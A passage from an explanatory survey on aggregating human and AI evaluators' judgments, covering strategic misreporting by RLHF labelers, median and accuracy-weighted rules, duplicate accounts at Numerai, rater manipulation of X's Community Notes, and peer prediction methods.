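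In one example, a labeler can gain by lying about something they don't care about. Suppose the first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on sources.

| | Satisfaction with A | Satisfaction with B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
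| First labeler, claiming to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false claim | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer trains the model to give A. If the first labeler claims to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, the developer chooses B. The first labeler's true satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Labelers can also exaggerate how strongly they feel, even if the form asks only which answer is better. The usual statistical model assumes that people choose inconsistently when two answers are close. Someone who slightly prefers one style might choose it in 60% of comparisons. If they choose it in 95% instead, the model infers a preference about seven times as strong. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the case where labelers always choose the answer they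 prefer and can misreport only which one that is. RLHF then approaches a rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, which nobody can gain by manipulating.

Labelers can also help their favorite answer win by ranking a strong rival lower than they really would. Ordinary RLHF resembles the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every other option a voter ranks below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* explains that this can give labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three labelers rank four answers A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer B moves A to the bottom of their ranking, A falls to 11 points and B wins. The paper recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate, models that represent different groups' preferences separately, and questions that collect more than a simple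 choice.

The worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct also relies on a feature that nobody cares about. One labeler, who strongly disagrees with the rest, pretends to have a strong preference about this feature. For example, if answers with bullet points also tend to have the content that labeler wants, pretending to love bullet points can pull the model towards that content. The others express no preference about bullet points, so their labels don't counteract the lie.

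Completely preventing manipulation can do more harm than the manipulation itself. The same paper proves that any training method that makes honesty every labeler's best policy, whatever the others do, will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of labelers. That is 25% with four labelers and 1% with 100, and more data does not raise the limit. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may both be bad for everybody.

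### Taking the median instead of the mean

To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. Their method then has four steps.

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's own choices.
2. Calculate a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across labelers. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
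4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in the set.

A median is hard to shift by exaggerating. If three labelers give a feature weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the third claims 1 instead, the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.47 but the median stays at 0.3. With plenty of data, the method turns each feature up if its median weight is positive and down if it is negative, so it is effectively a majority vote on each feature.

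The independence assumption is strong. An answer that cites more sources is usually longer, so a developer cannot adjust sources and brevity separately. A majority vote ignores how much people care. If two labelers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and the third gives it −0.9, the median rule increases the feature, although the third labeler loses far more than the other two gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the loss from using a median shrinks as labelers are added, but this depends on the median approaching the mean, which it would not do in a population where a minority cares much more than the majority.

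Even under its assumptions, the method removes the incentive to lie only approximately. A labeler's possible gain is at most of the order of √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Halving the limit therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The limit is looser if a labeler's comparisons cover only some of the ways the model could behave. The model's shortfall from the best possible average satisfaction is of the order of

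√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of labels is eight times as large.

Whether a median keeps people honest depends on what they want. Hao and Duan (2026) note that the median is a standard way to get honest reports from people who want the result to be close to their own preference. Under an average, someone who thinks a response deserves 7 out of 10 may give it a 10 to pull up a low rating. Under a median, a 10 has no more effect than a 7 if the middle rating is lower than both. In the 2024 paper, however, labelers want their own report to be the one chosen. Hao and Duan show that the labelers' reports can then all converge on an arbitrary value that has little to do with anyone's opinion.

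A median rule does not make Ada tell the truth about the tax scheme. She wants the answer judged correct, so she reports 1 under a median too. Her colleagues' reports of 0.5 would keep the median at 0.5 if all weights were equal, but with a weighted median, her 75% share would let her decide the verdict alone.

A panel that uses the median also gives up the benefit of learning who is accurate. If one evaluator is always right and certain, and two others always give the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the median loses 16 points on every item, however long the panel runs. Hao and Duan's accuracy weights would gradually shift the verdict towards the first evaluator.

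### Accuracy weights, payments and the choice of what to judge

Hao and Duan's scheme and the median rule address different problems. Weighting labelers by accuracy requires a right answer, which in Hao and Duan's 2024 version is the response that customers turn out to prefer when they use the model. A labeler with unusual tastes therefore loses weight even if they report those tastes honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues want the model to satisfy the labelers on average, so their median rule doesn't need a right answer.

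The 2026 version of Hao and Duan's scheme uses the same weighting rule but adds a result on how fast the weights respond to a better evaluator. If an established worker starts with a weight w₁ and a more accurate newcomer with w₂, the newcomer overtakes within

ln(w₁/w₂) / (αΔ)

rounds, where Δ is the smallest gap between their expected squared errors. Hao and Duan describe this as quick, because even a large initial advantage enters only through its logarithm. With α = 0.035 and a tenfold advantage, however, the limit is about 330 rounds if the newcomer is better by 0.2, or 20 points on the 100-point scale. If the newcomer is better by 5 points, it is about 1,300 rounds, longer than the 1,000 for which that α was designed. An established evaluator who starts to misreport occasionally, and so remains fairly accurate on average, could stay in charge for a long time.

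Payments can work where weights do not, because the organiser can charge labelers directly for changing the outcome. In a common design, each labeler pays the amount by which their participation reduces everyone else's satisfaction. In the example about brevity and sources, the first labeler's lie would raise their own satisfaction by 0.25 but lower the second labeler's by 0.5. The first labeler would have to pay 0.5, more than they gain, so they would do better to be honest. This design requires that the organiser can collect payments and that the labelers value the outcome in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and Hao and Duan mention complicated billing.

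All of these methods try to stop false reports, but an evaluator may be able to influence the verdict without making any. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) concerns ways to steer learned judgments with honest feedback. One way could be to choose which items to judge. Suppose a labeler favours short answers and honestly finds the short one better in 60 of 100 comparisons. If they submit only those 60, every label is true, but the developer sees a labeler who always prefers short answers. Budescu and Chen's volunteers also chose their own questions, and the contribution formula averages only over the items a person judged. This kind of selection is much harder if the organiser assigns the items and records which ones evaluators skip.

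## What can colluding evaluators or duplicate accounts do?

Someone with two accounts can gain weight on a contribution-weighted panel by giving the same honest report twice, because the second report takes credit away from rivals with similar views. Groups can also submit opposite forecasts so that one forecast will do well, or shift the consensus that a weighting rule uses as the right answer. The best evidence comes from Numerai, a hedge fund that pays people for improving a combined forecast, and from tests of Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate fact-checks.

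### Two accounts with one opinion

In the earlier example, four evaluators gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 to an event that occurred, and the first received 85% of the weight. If the first evaluator opens another account and reports 0.9 from both, the panel's score rises to 91. The table is a new calculation from Budescu and Chen's formula, not a published result.

| Report | Mean without it | Score without it | Contribution | Weight |
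|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 87.75 | +3.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 (copy) | 0.65 | 87.75 | +3.25 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 91.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.725 | 92.4 | −1.4 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.775 | 94.9 | −3.9 | 0% |

The two accounts only share the credit that the owner earned with one. But the report of 0.7 now equals the panel's mean, so its contribution falls from +1.2 to 0 and it loses its weight, which raises the owner's share from about 85% to 100%. A longer record doesn't necessarily prevent this. If these people gave the same reports about many events and 90% of the events occurred, the owner's share would still rise from 85% to 100%.

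Other weighting rules also reward the second account, though none of them gives its owner complete control in this example.

| Weights based on | Owner's share with one account | Owner's share with two |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | 85% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 61% | 80% |
| Own score | 29% | 45% |
| Nothing (equal weights) | 25% | 40% |

The copy moves the panel's report from 0.87 to 0.9, which is closer to the truth, but it also lets one person decide every later verdict, including those on which they are mistaken or have something to gain. Less accurate evaluators can also gain weight this way. If the evaluator who reported 0.7 had opened the second account instead, their share would have risen from 15% to 24%.

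An organiser who knows which accounts share an owner can treat them as one evaluator, which removes the advantage of having several. Identifying those accounts is harder. Identical reports are easy to spot, but an owner can add small differences. Similar reports don't prove common ownership either, since AI judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. The Influence Limiter of Resnick and Sami works without identifying duplicates, because it bounds the total damage from a chosen number of fake identities, but it gives honest newcomers almost no influence at first.

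### Why honesty rules can fail against a group

Rules that reward honest reporting don't prevent duplication, because both accounts can report honestly. Roughgarden and Schrijvers, for example, consider an expert who chooses one report to maximise one weight. Under multiplicative weights, all accounts usually start equal, and two accounts with identical reports lose weight at the same rate. Their owner therefore always has twice the weight, relative to each rival, that one account would have.

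Group incentive compatibility is the stricter requirement that no group of evaluators can gain by coordinating false reports, whatever everyone outside the group does. In a weak version, a group counts as gaining only if every member does better. A stronger version also rules out plans that raise the group's total while some members lose. Organisers need the stronger version if one person owns all the group's accounts or if members can compensate each other.

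Squared error fails the stronger version even though it gives each evaluator an incentive to report honestly. Suppose one evaluator believes an event has a probability of 0.4 and another believes 0.8. If they report honestly, they lose 36 + 4 = 40 points between them if the event occurs and 16 + 64 = 80 if it doesn't. If both report 0.6 instead, they lose 32 or 72. They save 8 points either way, because squared error penalises two unequal errors more than two equal errors with the same total.

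Each of the two would expect to do better individually by reporting honestly, so the plan needs trust or a side payment. Under the Weighted-Score Update of Freeman and colleagues, with four equal shares and a learning rate of 0.25, the plan raises the pair's combined share by 0.25 percentage points whatever the outcome. The panel's mean stays the same in this case, but the organiser no longer learns which of the two knows more.

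### Opposite forecasts at Numerai

Numerai asks data scientists to predict how stocks will perform relative to each other. Participants can stake NMR, the fund's cryptocurrency, on their forecasts. As Numerai's *Staking* explains, the fund combines the forecasts into a "Meta Model" in which larger stakes carry more weight and unstaked forecasts carry none. Numerai pays more NMR for good scores and destroys part of the stake for bad ones, so successful participants gain weight over time.

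Weighting by stake removes the simplest reason for duplication, because someone who divides 100 NMR among ten accounts has no more weight than before. But it also lets people buy influence. In the discussion of Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, a participant calculated that the 50 largest stakes accounted for 63.3% of the Meta Model's weight. Thirty-three of those 50 had done worse than average over the past year, and they accounted for 48.7%.

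Numerai at first paid mainly for accuracy, which it measured by the correlation between a forecast and the later results. It also paid a bonus to accounts near the top of its leaderboard, without a matching penalty for those near the bottom. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes how a participant can exploit this by submitting a risky forecast from one account and its exact opposite from another, with equal stakes. One account loses what the other earns for accuracy, but one of them will probably rank high and collect the bonus, so the participant can make money without knowing anything about stocks.

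In October 2019, someone staked 40 NMR on each of three accounts on the same day. The three accounts' scores added up to zero in every round. This gave the owner the same protection as a pair of opposites, but three chances of a high rank. In less than six months, the 120 NMR grew to 222, of which one account held 167. Numerai had suspected two of the accounts for some time, but their scores did not quite cancel, and it could not prove the connection until it found the third. In a May 2020 blog post, *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination*, a participant warned that a less exact version of the trick would be hard to catch and still somewhat profitable.

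Numerai first announced that it would ban the accounts and cancel their earnings, but then relented and only excluded them from the bonus. One reason was that the owner had never moved NMR between the accounts to keep the stakes equal. Once one account held most of the NMR, its losses would no longer cancel out, so the owner was taking a real risk. Numerai also decided that it was responsible for writing rules that people could not exploit. It set the bonus to end on September 9, 2020, according to Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks*.

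Budescu and Chen's rule has a similar weakness, because an account with a negative contribution gets zero weight however badly it does. Suppose two honest evaluators report 0.6, and someone who knows nothing reports 0.9 from one account and 0.1 from another. The rule gives the 0.9 account about 80% of the weight if the event occurs, and the 0.1 account all of it if the event doesn't. Requiring a minimum record gives some protection.

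### Numerai's attempts to measure contribution

While phasing out the bonus, Numerai began to pay for Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. The original version worked as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of 67% of the participants with stakes, and give the participant being scored the average stake.
2. Combine the sample's forecasts and measure the combination's accuracy.
3. Remove the participant and measure the accuracy again.
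4. Repeat this 20 times, average the differences and multiply by the number of people with stakes.

This is close to Budescu and Chen's measure, except that each sample leaves some people out. When someone else makes nearly the same forecast, a forecaster can therefore get more credit than under ordinary leave-one-out scoring. Participants could choose to be paid by accuracy or by MMC. Numerai calculated that 84 of its top 100 participants would have earned more from MMC, compared with 37 of those ranked between 200 and 300.

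A better combined forecast doesn't always make Numerai's fund more money, because Numerai limits the risks in its portfolio and may ignore part of the forecast. It therefore developed a score called True Contribution. To calculate the first version, Numerai removed each participant in turn, built a new portfolio and compared the returns. It found that the results depended heavily on stakes. Participants with small stakes always scored close to zero, and identical forecasts could get different scores.

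The final version instead measured how much the portfolio's return would change if a participant's stake were slightly larger. Identical forecasts then got the same score whatever their stakes. To reduce the effect of overlap between forecasts, Numerai averaged the score over 100 runs, each with a random half of the stakes set to zero. When a participant asked whether the score was vulnerable to opposite forecasts, Numerai's *True Contribution Details* answered that an opposite forecast would get exactly the opposite score and that there was no longer a bonus to collect.

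True Contribution failed for other reasons. Participants could not calculate it themselves, and it depended on portfolio settings that Numerai changed from time to time. It was also optional, and many people with large stakes who were making the portfolio worse chose to be paid for accuracy alone and lost little. Stakes returned 30.65% on average over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund did poorly.

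Late in 2023, Numerai proposed to pay only for MMC. Some participants objected that everyone would then chase whatever the Meta Model was currently missing, which could make it swing back and forth. The rule that took effect on January 2, 2024 kept some payment for accuracy, with multipliers of 0.5 for accuracy and 2 for MMC. Numerai also simplified the MMC formula. With forecasts rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, it is

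MMC = cov(p, y) − r × cov(m, y),

where p is the participant's forecast, m is the Meta Model, y is the later result and r is the correlation between p and m. If p and m each have a covariance of 0.03 with the result and r is 0.9, the participant's MMC is 0.03 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.003. A copy of the Meta Model scores zero.

Duplicate accounts gain much less from Numerai's system than from Budescu and Chen's rule. If a group puts large stakes on one forecast, it pulls the Meta Model towards that forecast and lowers its own Meta Model Contribution (MMC). Anyone with a similar forecast also scores lower, but the group doesn't receive what they lose. This is because Numerai pays each person in proportion to their stake and score instead of dividing a fixed total. The group may still gain influence later if its rivals' stakes shrink.

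Numerai changed the multipliers three times in 2026 (Numerai, 2026). On January 1 they rose to 0.75 for accuracy and 2.25 for contribution (MMC). On August 28 they became 3 and 15, for scores measured over 60 days, and participants could gain or lose at most their whole stake in a round. On November 6 they became 8 and 32, and Numerai began to use neutralised scores, which remove the part of a forecast that certain known factors explain. After each change, the multiplier for contribution was three to five times the one for accuracy.

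The November rules also let participants gain up to 200% of their stake in a round, while they can still lose only 100%. This brings back some of the asymmetry behind the old exploit. If the weighted score on a forecast is 1.5, its owner gains 150% of the stake, but an equal stake on the opposite forecast loses only 100%. The two stakes still cancel out if neither score is above 1, so the trick pays only if scores are often very high.

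A further rule, planned for rounds from November 14, works against such pairs. It reduces gains, but not losses, on forecasts with high "churn", meaning that they change a lot over time. If c is the churn, participants keep a fraction

min(1, 2 / (1 + e^(10(c − 0.1))))

of their gains. That is all of them up to a churn of 0.1, but only 54% at 0.2, as Numerai's *Staking* page for a sister tournament calculates. With that much churn, the pair in the example would lose 19% of one stake instead of gaining 50%.

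### How Community Notes combines ratings

Numerai eventually learns how the stocks performed. Community Notes has no such check, so a group can try to change what counts as the right answer. Contributors on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a model in which

rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

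Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm estimates the leanings from the pattern of ratings, and they usually correspond to political sides. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if its quality is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous, and half of them have a leaning of +1 and half −1. If one side gives a note an average of 1 and the other gives it 0, the model estimates its quality as 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33 and its leaning as 0.5, so X doesn't publish it. If both sides give a note an average of 0.7, the model estimates its quality as 0.7 − 0.17 = 0.53 and its leaning as 0, so X publishes it. (The real algorithm also shrinks these estimates somewhat towards zero.) One side therefore can't get a note published just by voting for it in large numbers.

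New accounts can exploit this design. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the algorithm treats a new rater's leaning as near zero until it has enough ratings to estimate one. New partisans therefore look like neutral raters, whose opinions affect the estimated quality most.

X also has a filter against unreliable raters. It ignores anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's final decisions less than two-thirds of the time.

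### What a small minority can suppress

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread among notes and raters much as they are on X. Because they had set the true quality of every note, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even in their baseline, which had no bad raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes.

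Truong and colleagues then added raters who recognised helpful notes and rated them down.

| Notes that bad raters attack | Share of raters who are bad | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All helpful notes, every time | About 12% | X publishes no helpful notes |
| All helpful notes, about 70% of the time | More than 20% | X publishes no helpful notes |
| Helpful notes with one leaning, every time | About 20% | X publishes none of the targeted notes |
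| The same, with the most damaging mix of biases among all raters | About 5% | X fails to publish 90% of the targeted notes |

When bad raters attacked only one side's notes, the share of those notes that X would publish fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. The attack was easier when raters were politically polarised or mostly chose notes from one side.

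The filter worked well against small numbers of bad raters. In the untargeted attack, it failed when bad raters reached about 12%, because their many low ratings changed the algorithm's decisions. The bad raters then agreed with those decisions, so the filter no longer removed them. They did not need to communicate, since each could rate down any note that seemed helpful.

Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated rating on X, but these thresholds come from simulations. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be nearly 140,000. An attack on particular notes could take far fewer accounts, because a real group could concentrate on a few notes, while the simulations assigned notes to raters at random. The average note on X has about 71 ratings, and 20% of that is only about 14.

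A sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side could reveal a targeted attack. To notice this fall, X would need to know which side each note favours, and its own estimates of this become unreliable under attack. An attack on all helpful notes is harder to detect, because detecting it requires an independent check of the published notes' quality. Truong and colleagues also suggest filtering out raters who undervalue published notes, but they did not test this.

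### Giving each rater a learned weight

After adjusting for leaning, X's model counts all raters equally. Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a weight ρ, so that the model becomes

rating = μ + rater's generosity + ρ × note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

The weight, ρ, measures how strongly a rater responds to quality. To estimate it, the algorithm subtracts the rater's generosity, the effect of leaning, and μ from each rating, then compares the adjusted ratings with the notes' estimated quality. Suppose two notes have estimated qualities of +0.4 and −0.4. A rater whose adjusted ratings are +0.4 and −0.4 has a ρ of 1, and one whose adjusted ratings are +0.2 and −0.2 has a ρ of 0.5. The algorithm pulls these estimates towards 1, especially for raters with short records. It then uses the weights to re-estimate the notes' quality, and repeats the process.

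Goyal and colleagues rejected a simpler weight that gives more influence to raters whose ratings are easy to predict. Strong partisans are very predictable, so the most extreme raters would have gained the most influence.

They tested their method on 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The weights appear to be stable for raters with many ratings. Weights computed from two random halves of each rater's record had a correlation of 0.89 among raters with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.41 among all raters. Most weights were close to 1, and only about 1% of raters lost more than half their influence.

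For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy. This matters because notes often appear only after a misleading post has spread. But Goyal and colleagues measured each model's accuracy against its own later estimates, so a model whose estimates quickly converged on a wrong value would also have scored well. They therefore also compared the models on simulated data, where they knew each note's true quality. When 30% of the simulated raters were bad, the new method's error was 26% smaller than that of X's model.

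The weights also separated careless and partisan raters from honest ones well. In another test, Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters. One third of these raters voted by political leaning, one third voted at random, and one third always chose "helpful". The AUC was about 0.96, so a randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen corrupted one about 96% of the time. The corrupted raters still had average weights of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so they kept about half their influence.

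The result hardly changed even with 100,000 corrupted raters, more than half of the active raters in the test. That share is much higher than the 12% that broke X's algorithm in the simulations by Truong and colleagues, but the attacks were different. The corrupted raters pushed in different directions and left the consensus mostly unchanged, while the bad raters in Truong's simulations all pushed helpful notes down. Goyal and colleagues did not test their weights against that attack.

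They did test organised groups with good records, forming 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters who all had real histories of at least 50 ratings. Each group gave the lowest rating to between 10 and 80 high-quality notes from the opposite political side. The new weights reduced the resulting shift in the notes' quality scores by 8.2% for groups of 10, 28.9% for groups of 20, 38.8% for groups of 40 and 31.4% for groups of 80.

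These percentages refer to squared displacement, which makes the protection look larger than it is. With groups of 80, the typical shift in a targeted note's score fell from 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations, a reduction of 17%. This reduction ranged from 4% to 22% across the four group sizes. The attackers in the largest groups made up less than 2% of all raters.

The protection was weak partly because the attackers had earned normal weights before they began. A rater's whole history determines ρ, so a few false ratings barely change it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who understands the rule could build up a reputation and then use it on a few targets, as Ada did with the tax scheme. They consider a coordinated group a more fundamental problem, because it can shift the estimated quality of the notes. The algorithm compares each rater's ratings with those estimates, so honest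 raters who disagree with the group can lose weight while its members gain it.

They suggest making older ratings count less, so that people can't rely forever on an old reputation. The weights could also start near 0 instead of 1, so that new accounts would have to earn their influence. X would then need more ratings before publishing a note, which would offset some of the time the new weights save.

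## Can weights be trusted when nobody learns the right answer?

Peer prediction compares evaluators' reports only with each other, so an organiser can use it on items that nobody will check. If evaluators make mistakes independently, it can make honest reporting their best strategy and identify the more accurate evaluators. If they share mistakes, it can fail badly, because it can't distinguish agreement about the truth from any other kind of agreement. It is therefore risky to rely on peer prediction alone to weight a panel of AI models, which may share mistakes.

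Dawid and Skene's method also works without right answers, but it takes the reports as given. Peer prediction started as a way to pay people so that they would want to report honestly.

### Using one report to predict another

Suppose Ada and Ben each judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Half of the answers are correct. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When Ada judges an answer correct, the chance that Ben does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

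In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed how an organiser who knows this figure can reward honesty. The organiser treats Ada's report as a forecast of Ben's. If Ada says "correct", the forecast gives a 68% chance that Ben will say "correct", and if she says "incorrect", it gives a 32% chance. A proper scoring rule then compares the forecast with what Ben actually says. With the quadratic score, Ada can expect 78.2 points for honestly saying "correct" and 65.3 for lying, as long as Ben is honest. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits this method as the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without checking any answers. In such an equilibrium, anyone who deviates while the others stay honest can expect a lower score.

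*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the organiser has to know in advance how the evaluators' judgments are related. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If Ben says "correct" every time without reading anything, Ada does best by doing the same, and both earn 89.8 points, more than two honest reviewers would earn. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that this flaw is unavoidable when two people judge a single yes-or-no item and report only their judgments.

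Experimental evidence is mixed on how much this matters. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) says that people in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues were willing and able to coordinate on uninformative reports. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study without this problem, but its participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on one.

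Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, does not require knowing how judgments are related. It asks each evaluator for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the group predicts that 30% will say "incorrect", and 40% do. Each "incorrect" then scores log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, and each "correct" scores log(0.6/0.7) = −0.15. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

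This rule rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds an answer incorrect therefore expects that view to be more common than the group predicts. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that organisers will adopt such methods, because asking for predictions makes the task cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

### Comparing the same item with different items

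In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to avoid rewarding evaluators who agree without making an effort, at least for yes-or-no questions. Their method needs only two evaluators and three items.

1. Choose an item that both Ada and Ben judged, and give both of them 1 point if their answers match.
2. Choose another item that Ada judged and a third that Ben judged, and subtract 1 point if those two answers match.
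3. Keep the choice of items secret, so that neither can treat any item differently.

The score therefore measures how much more often the two agree about the same item than they would by chance. The table shows the average score in the example.

| What they report | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Ada is honest and Ben guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
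| Both always say "correct" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ada is honest and Ben reverses every judgment | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every judgment | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both say "correct" if the answer is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Always saying "correct" now earns nothing, because the two evaluators agree just as often on different items as on the same one. If both reverse every judgment, they earn as much as they would by being honest, but they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing over honesty. No other strategy earns as much as honesty if evaluators can only choose how to turn their judgments into reports.

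With more than two possible answers, this rule can fail. When two teachers grade essays from 1 to 5 and one gives a 1, the other will often give a 2. Both can then earn more by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition that rules out such tricks held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

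Their solution, called Correlated Agreement, counts two different grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For grades i and j, the organiser calculates

Δ = P(i and j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j),

and treats the pair as a match if Δ is positive. No combination of strategies can then pay more than honesty, and anyone who reports without looking at the work has an expected score of zero. The organiser can estimate Δ from the reports themselves, but the number of items this takes grows with the cube of the number of possible grades. Five grades need about 16 times as many items as two.

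A rule in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) has an even stronger guarantee, that honest reporting is each evaluator's best strategy whatever the others do. But it can be useless on small samples. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that it would always give everyone a score of zero in their simulated classes, where each student graded four pieces of work on an 11-grade scale.

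These guarantees apply to people who want a higher score. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business, and Ada's interest in her tax scheme is a similar outside motive. They also assume in their proofs that evaluators value every extra point equally, which may not be true if the organiser converts scores into shares of a total weight or keeps only the highest scorers.

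### When everyone reports the length of the answer

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. If half of the chatbot's answers are long and both reviewers report only whether an answer is long, they score 0.50, nearly three times their score for honest work. They also avoid the effort of checking the answers.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that evaluators either form the judgment the organiser asked for or don't look at the work at all. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that real work has many other features evaluators could report, such as an essay's length or its average number of syllables per word. Burrell and Schoenebeck give typing errors and the quality of the introduction as further examples.

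In the example, reporting such a feature can easily earn more than honesty. If two independent reviewers are each right with probability p and half of the answers are correct, honesty earns (2p − 1)²/2. If both can see a feature perfectly and it appears in a share q of the answers, reporting it earns 2q(1 − q). When reviewers are right 80% of the time, reporting any feature that appears in more than 10% and less than 90% of the answers earns more than honesty. Even when they are right 95% of the time, this holds for features that appear in between 28% and 72% of the answers.

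If length has nothing to do with correctness, Ada scores zero when she reports length while Ben is honest. But she also scores zero when she is honest while Ben reports length. Both habits are therefore stable, and once Ada and Ben have settled on the worse one, reporting length, neither can raise their score by switching alone.

People would probably have to communicate to start such a habit. AI judges may already have one, since they can share a preference for long or neatly formatted answers, as Shin and Sala observed. Shnayder and colleagues prove that evaluators have no reason to switch to reporting another feature if reporting the intended judgment earns a higher score than any other feature could. To use this result, an organiser would have to know which features evaluators might report and how closely they would agree on each.

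### Picking good forecasters without knowing the outcomes

If evaluators report honestly, their peer scores can be used to estimate their accuracy. If two evaluators are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, their score in the yes-or-no example is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)/2. This is half the product that Dawid and Skene's approach uses to recover accuracy. Among colleagues who are right 80% of the time, an evaluator who is right 90% of the time scores 0.24, and one who is right 60% of the time scores 0.06.

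Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested this on 14 sets of human forecasts, from panels of 20 to 3,086 people. They ranked the forecasters by five peer prediction scores, without using any outcomes. For each question, they then took a plain average of the forecasts from the highest-ranked people who had answered it, keeping 10% of the whole panel or ten people, whichever was larger.

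The table converts their results to the 100-point quadratic score. The ranges cover the five ways of ranking forecasters.

| Forecasts | Average of everyone | Average of those with the best peer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all 14 data sets | 85.5 | 88.5–89.0 |
| 948 people, 111 questions | 91.3 | 96.1–96.8 |
| 32 people, 50 questions | 82.7 | 93.7–94.6 |
| 551 people, 80 questions | 90.8 | 90.2–90.7 |
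| 20 people, 90 questions | 76.4 | 73.2–73.9 |

Across all 14 data sets, selecting forecasters by peer scores removed 21% to 24% of the plain average's shortfall from 100. Contribution weights removed a similar 28% in Budescu and Chen's first study, although the questions and people were different. Depending on the peer score used, the selected group did significantly better than the full group on eight to ten data sets and significantly worse on one. In the data set with 948 people, peer scores worked as well as ranking forecasters by their true accuracy, which the organiser could have known only afterwards.

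In the last row, the selected group scored below 75, a score anyone can get by always answering 50%. The majority was right on only 62% of those questions, so many forecasters may have agreed on wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five peer scores helped on another data set where the majority was right only 58% of the time. An organiser who didn't know the outcomes could not have known which case applied.

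Asking people to predict each other's forecasts, an approach similar to Prelec's method, helped less. Seven of the data sets included such predictions, and an aggregation method that used them scored 78.9 on average, slightly below the plain average's 79.5. Another method inferred the answers and the forecasters' reliability together, as Dawid and Skene's does. It got one data set exactly right but did much worse on others than answering 50% every time. Wang and colleagues suggest that peer scores were more robust because they were used only to choose forecasters, whose forecasts were then simply averaged.

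The forecasters did not know anyone would rank them this way, so these results show that peer scores can measure skill, but not that they keep people honest. Wang and colleagues also found smaller gains on the three data sets where people had made fewer forecasts.

### Measuring evaluators and keeping them honest

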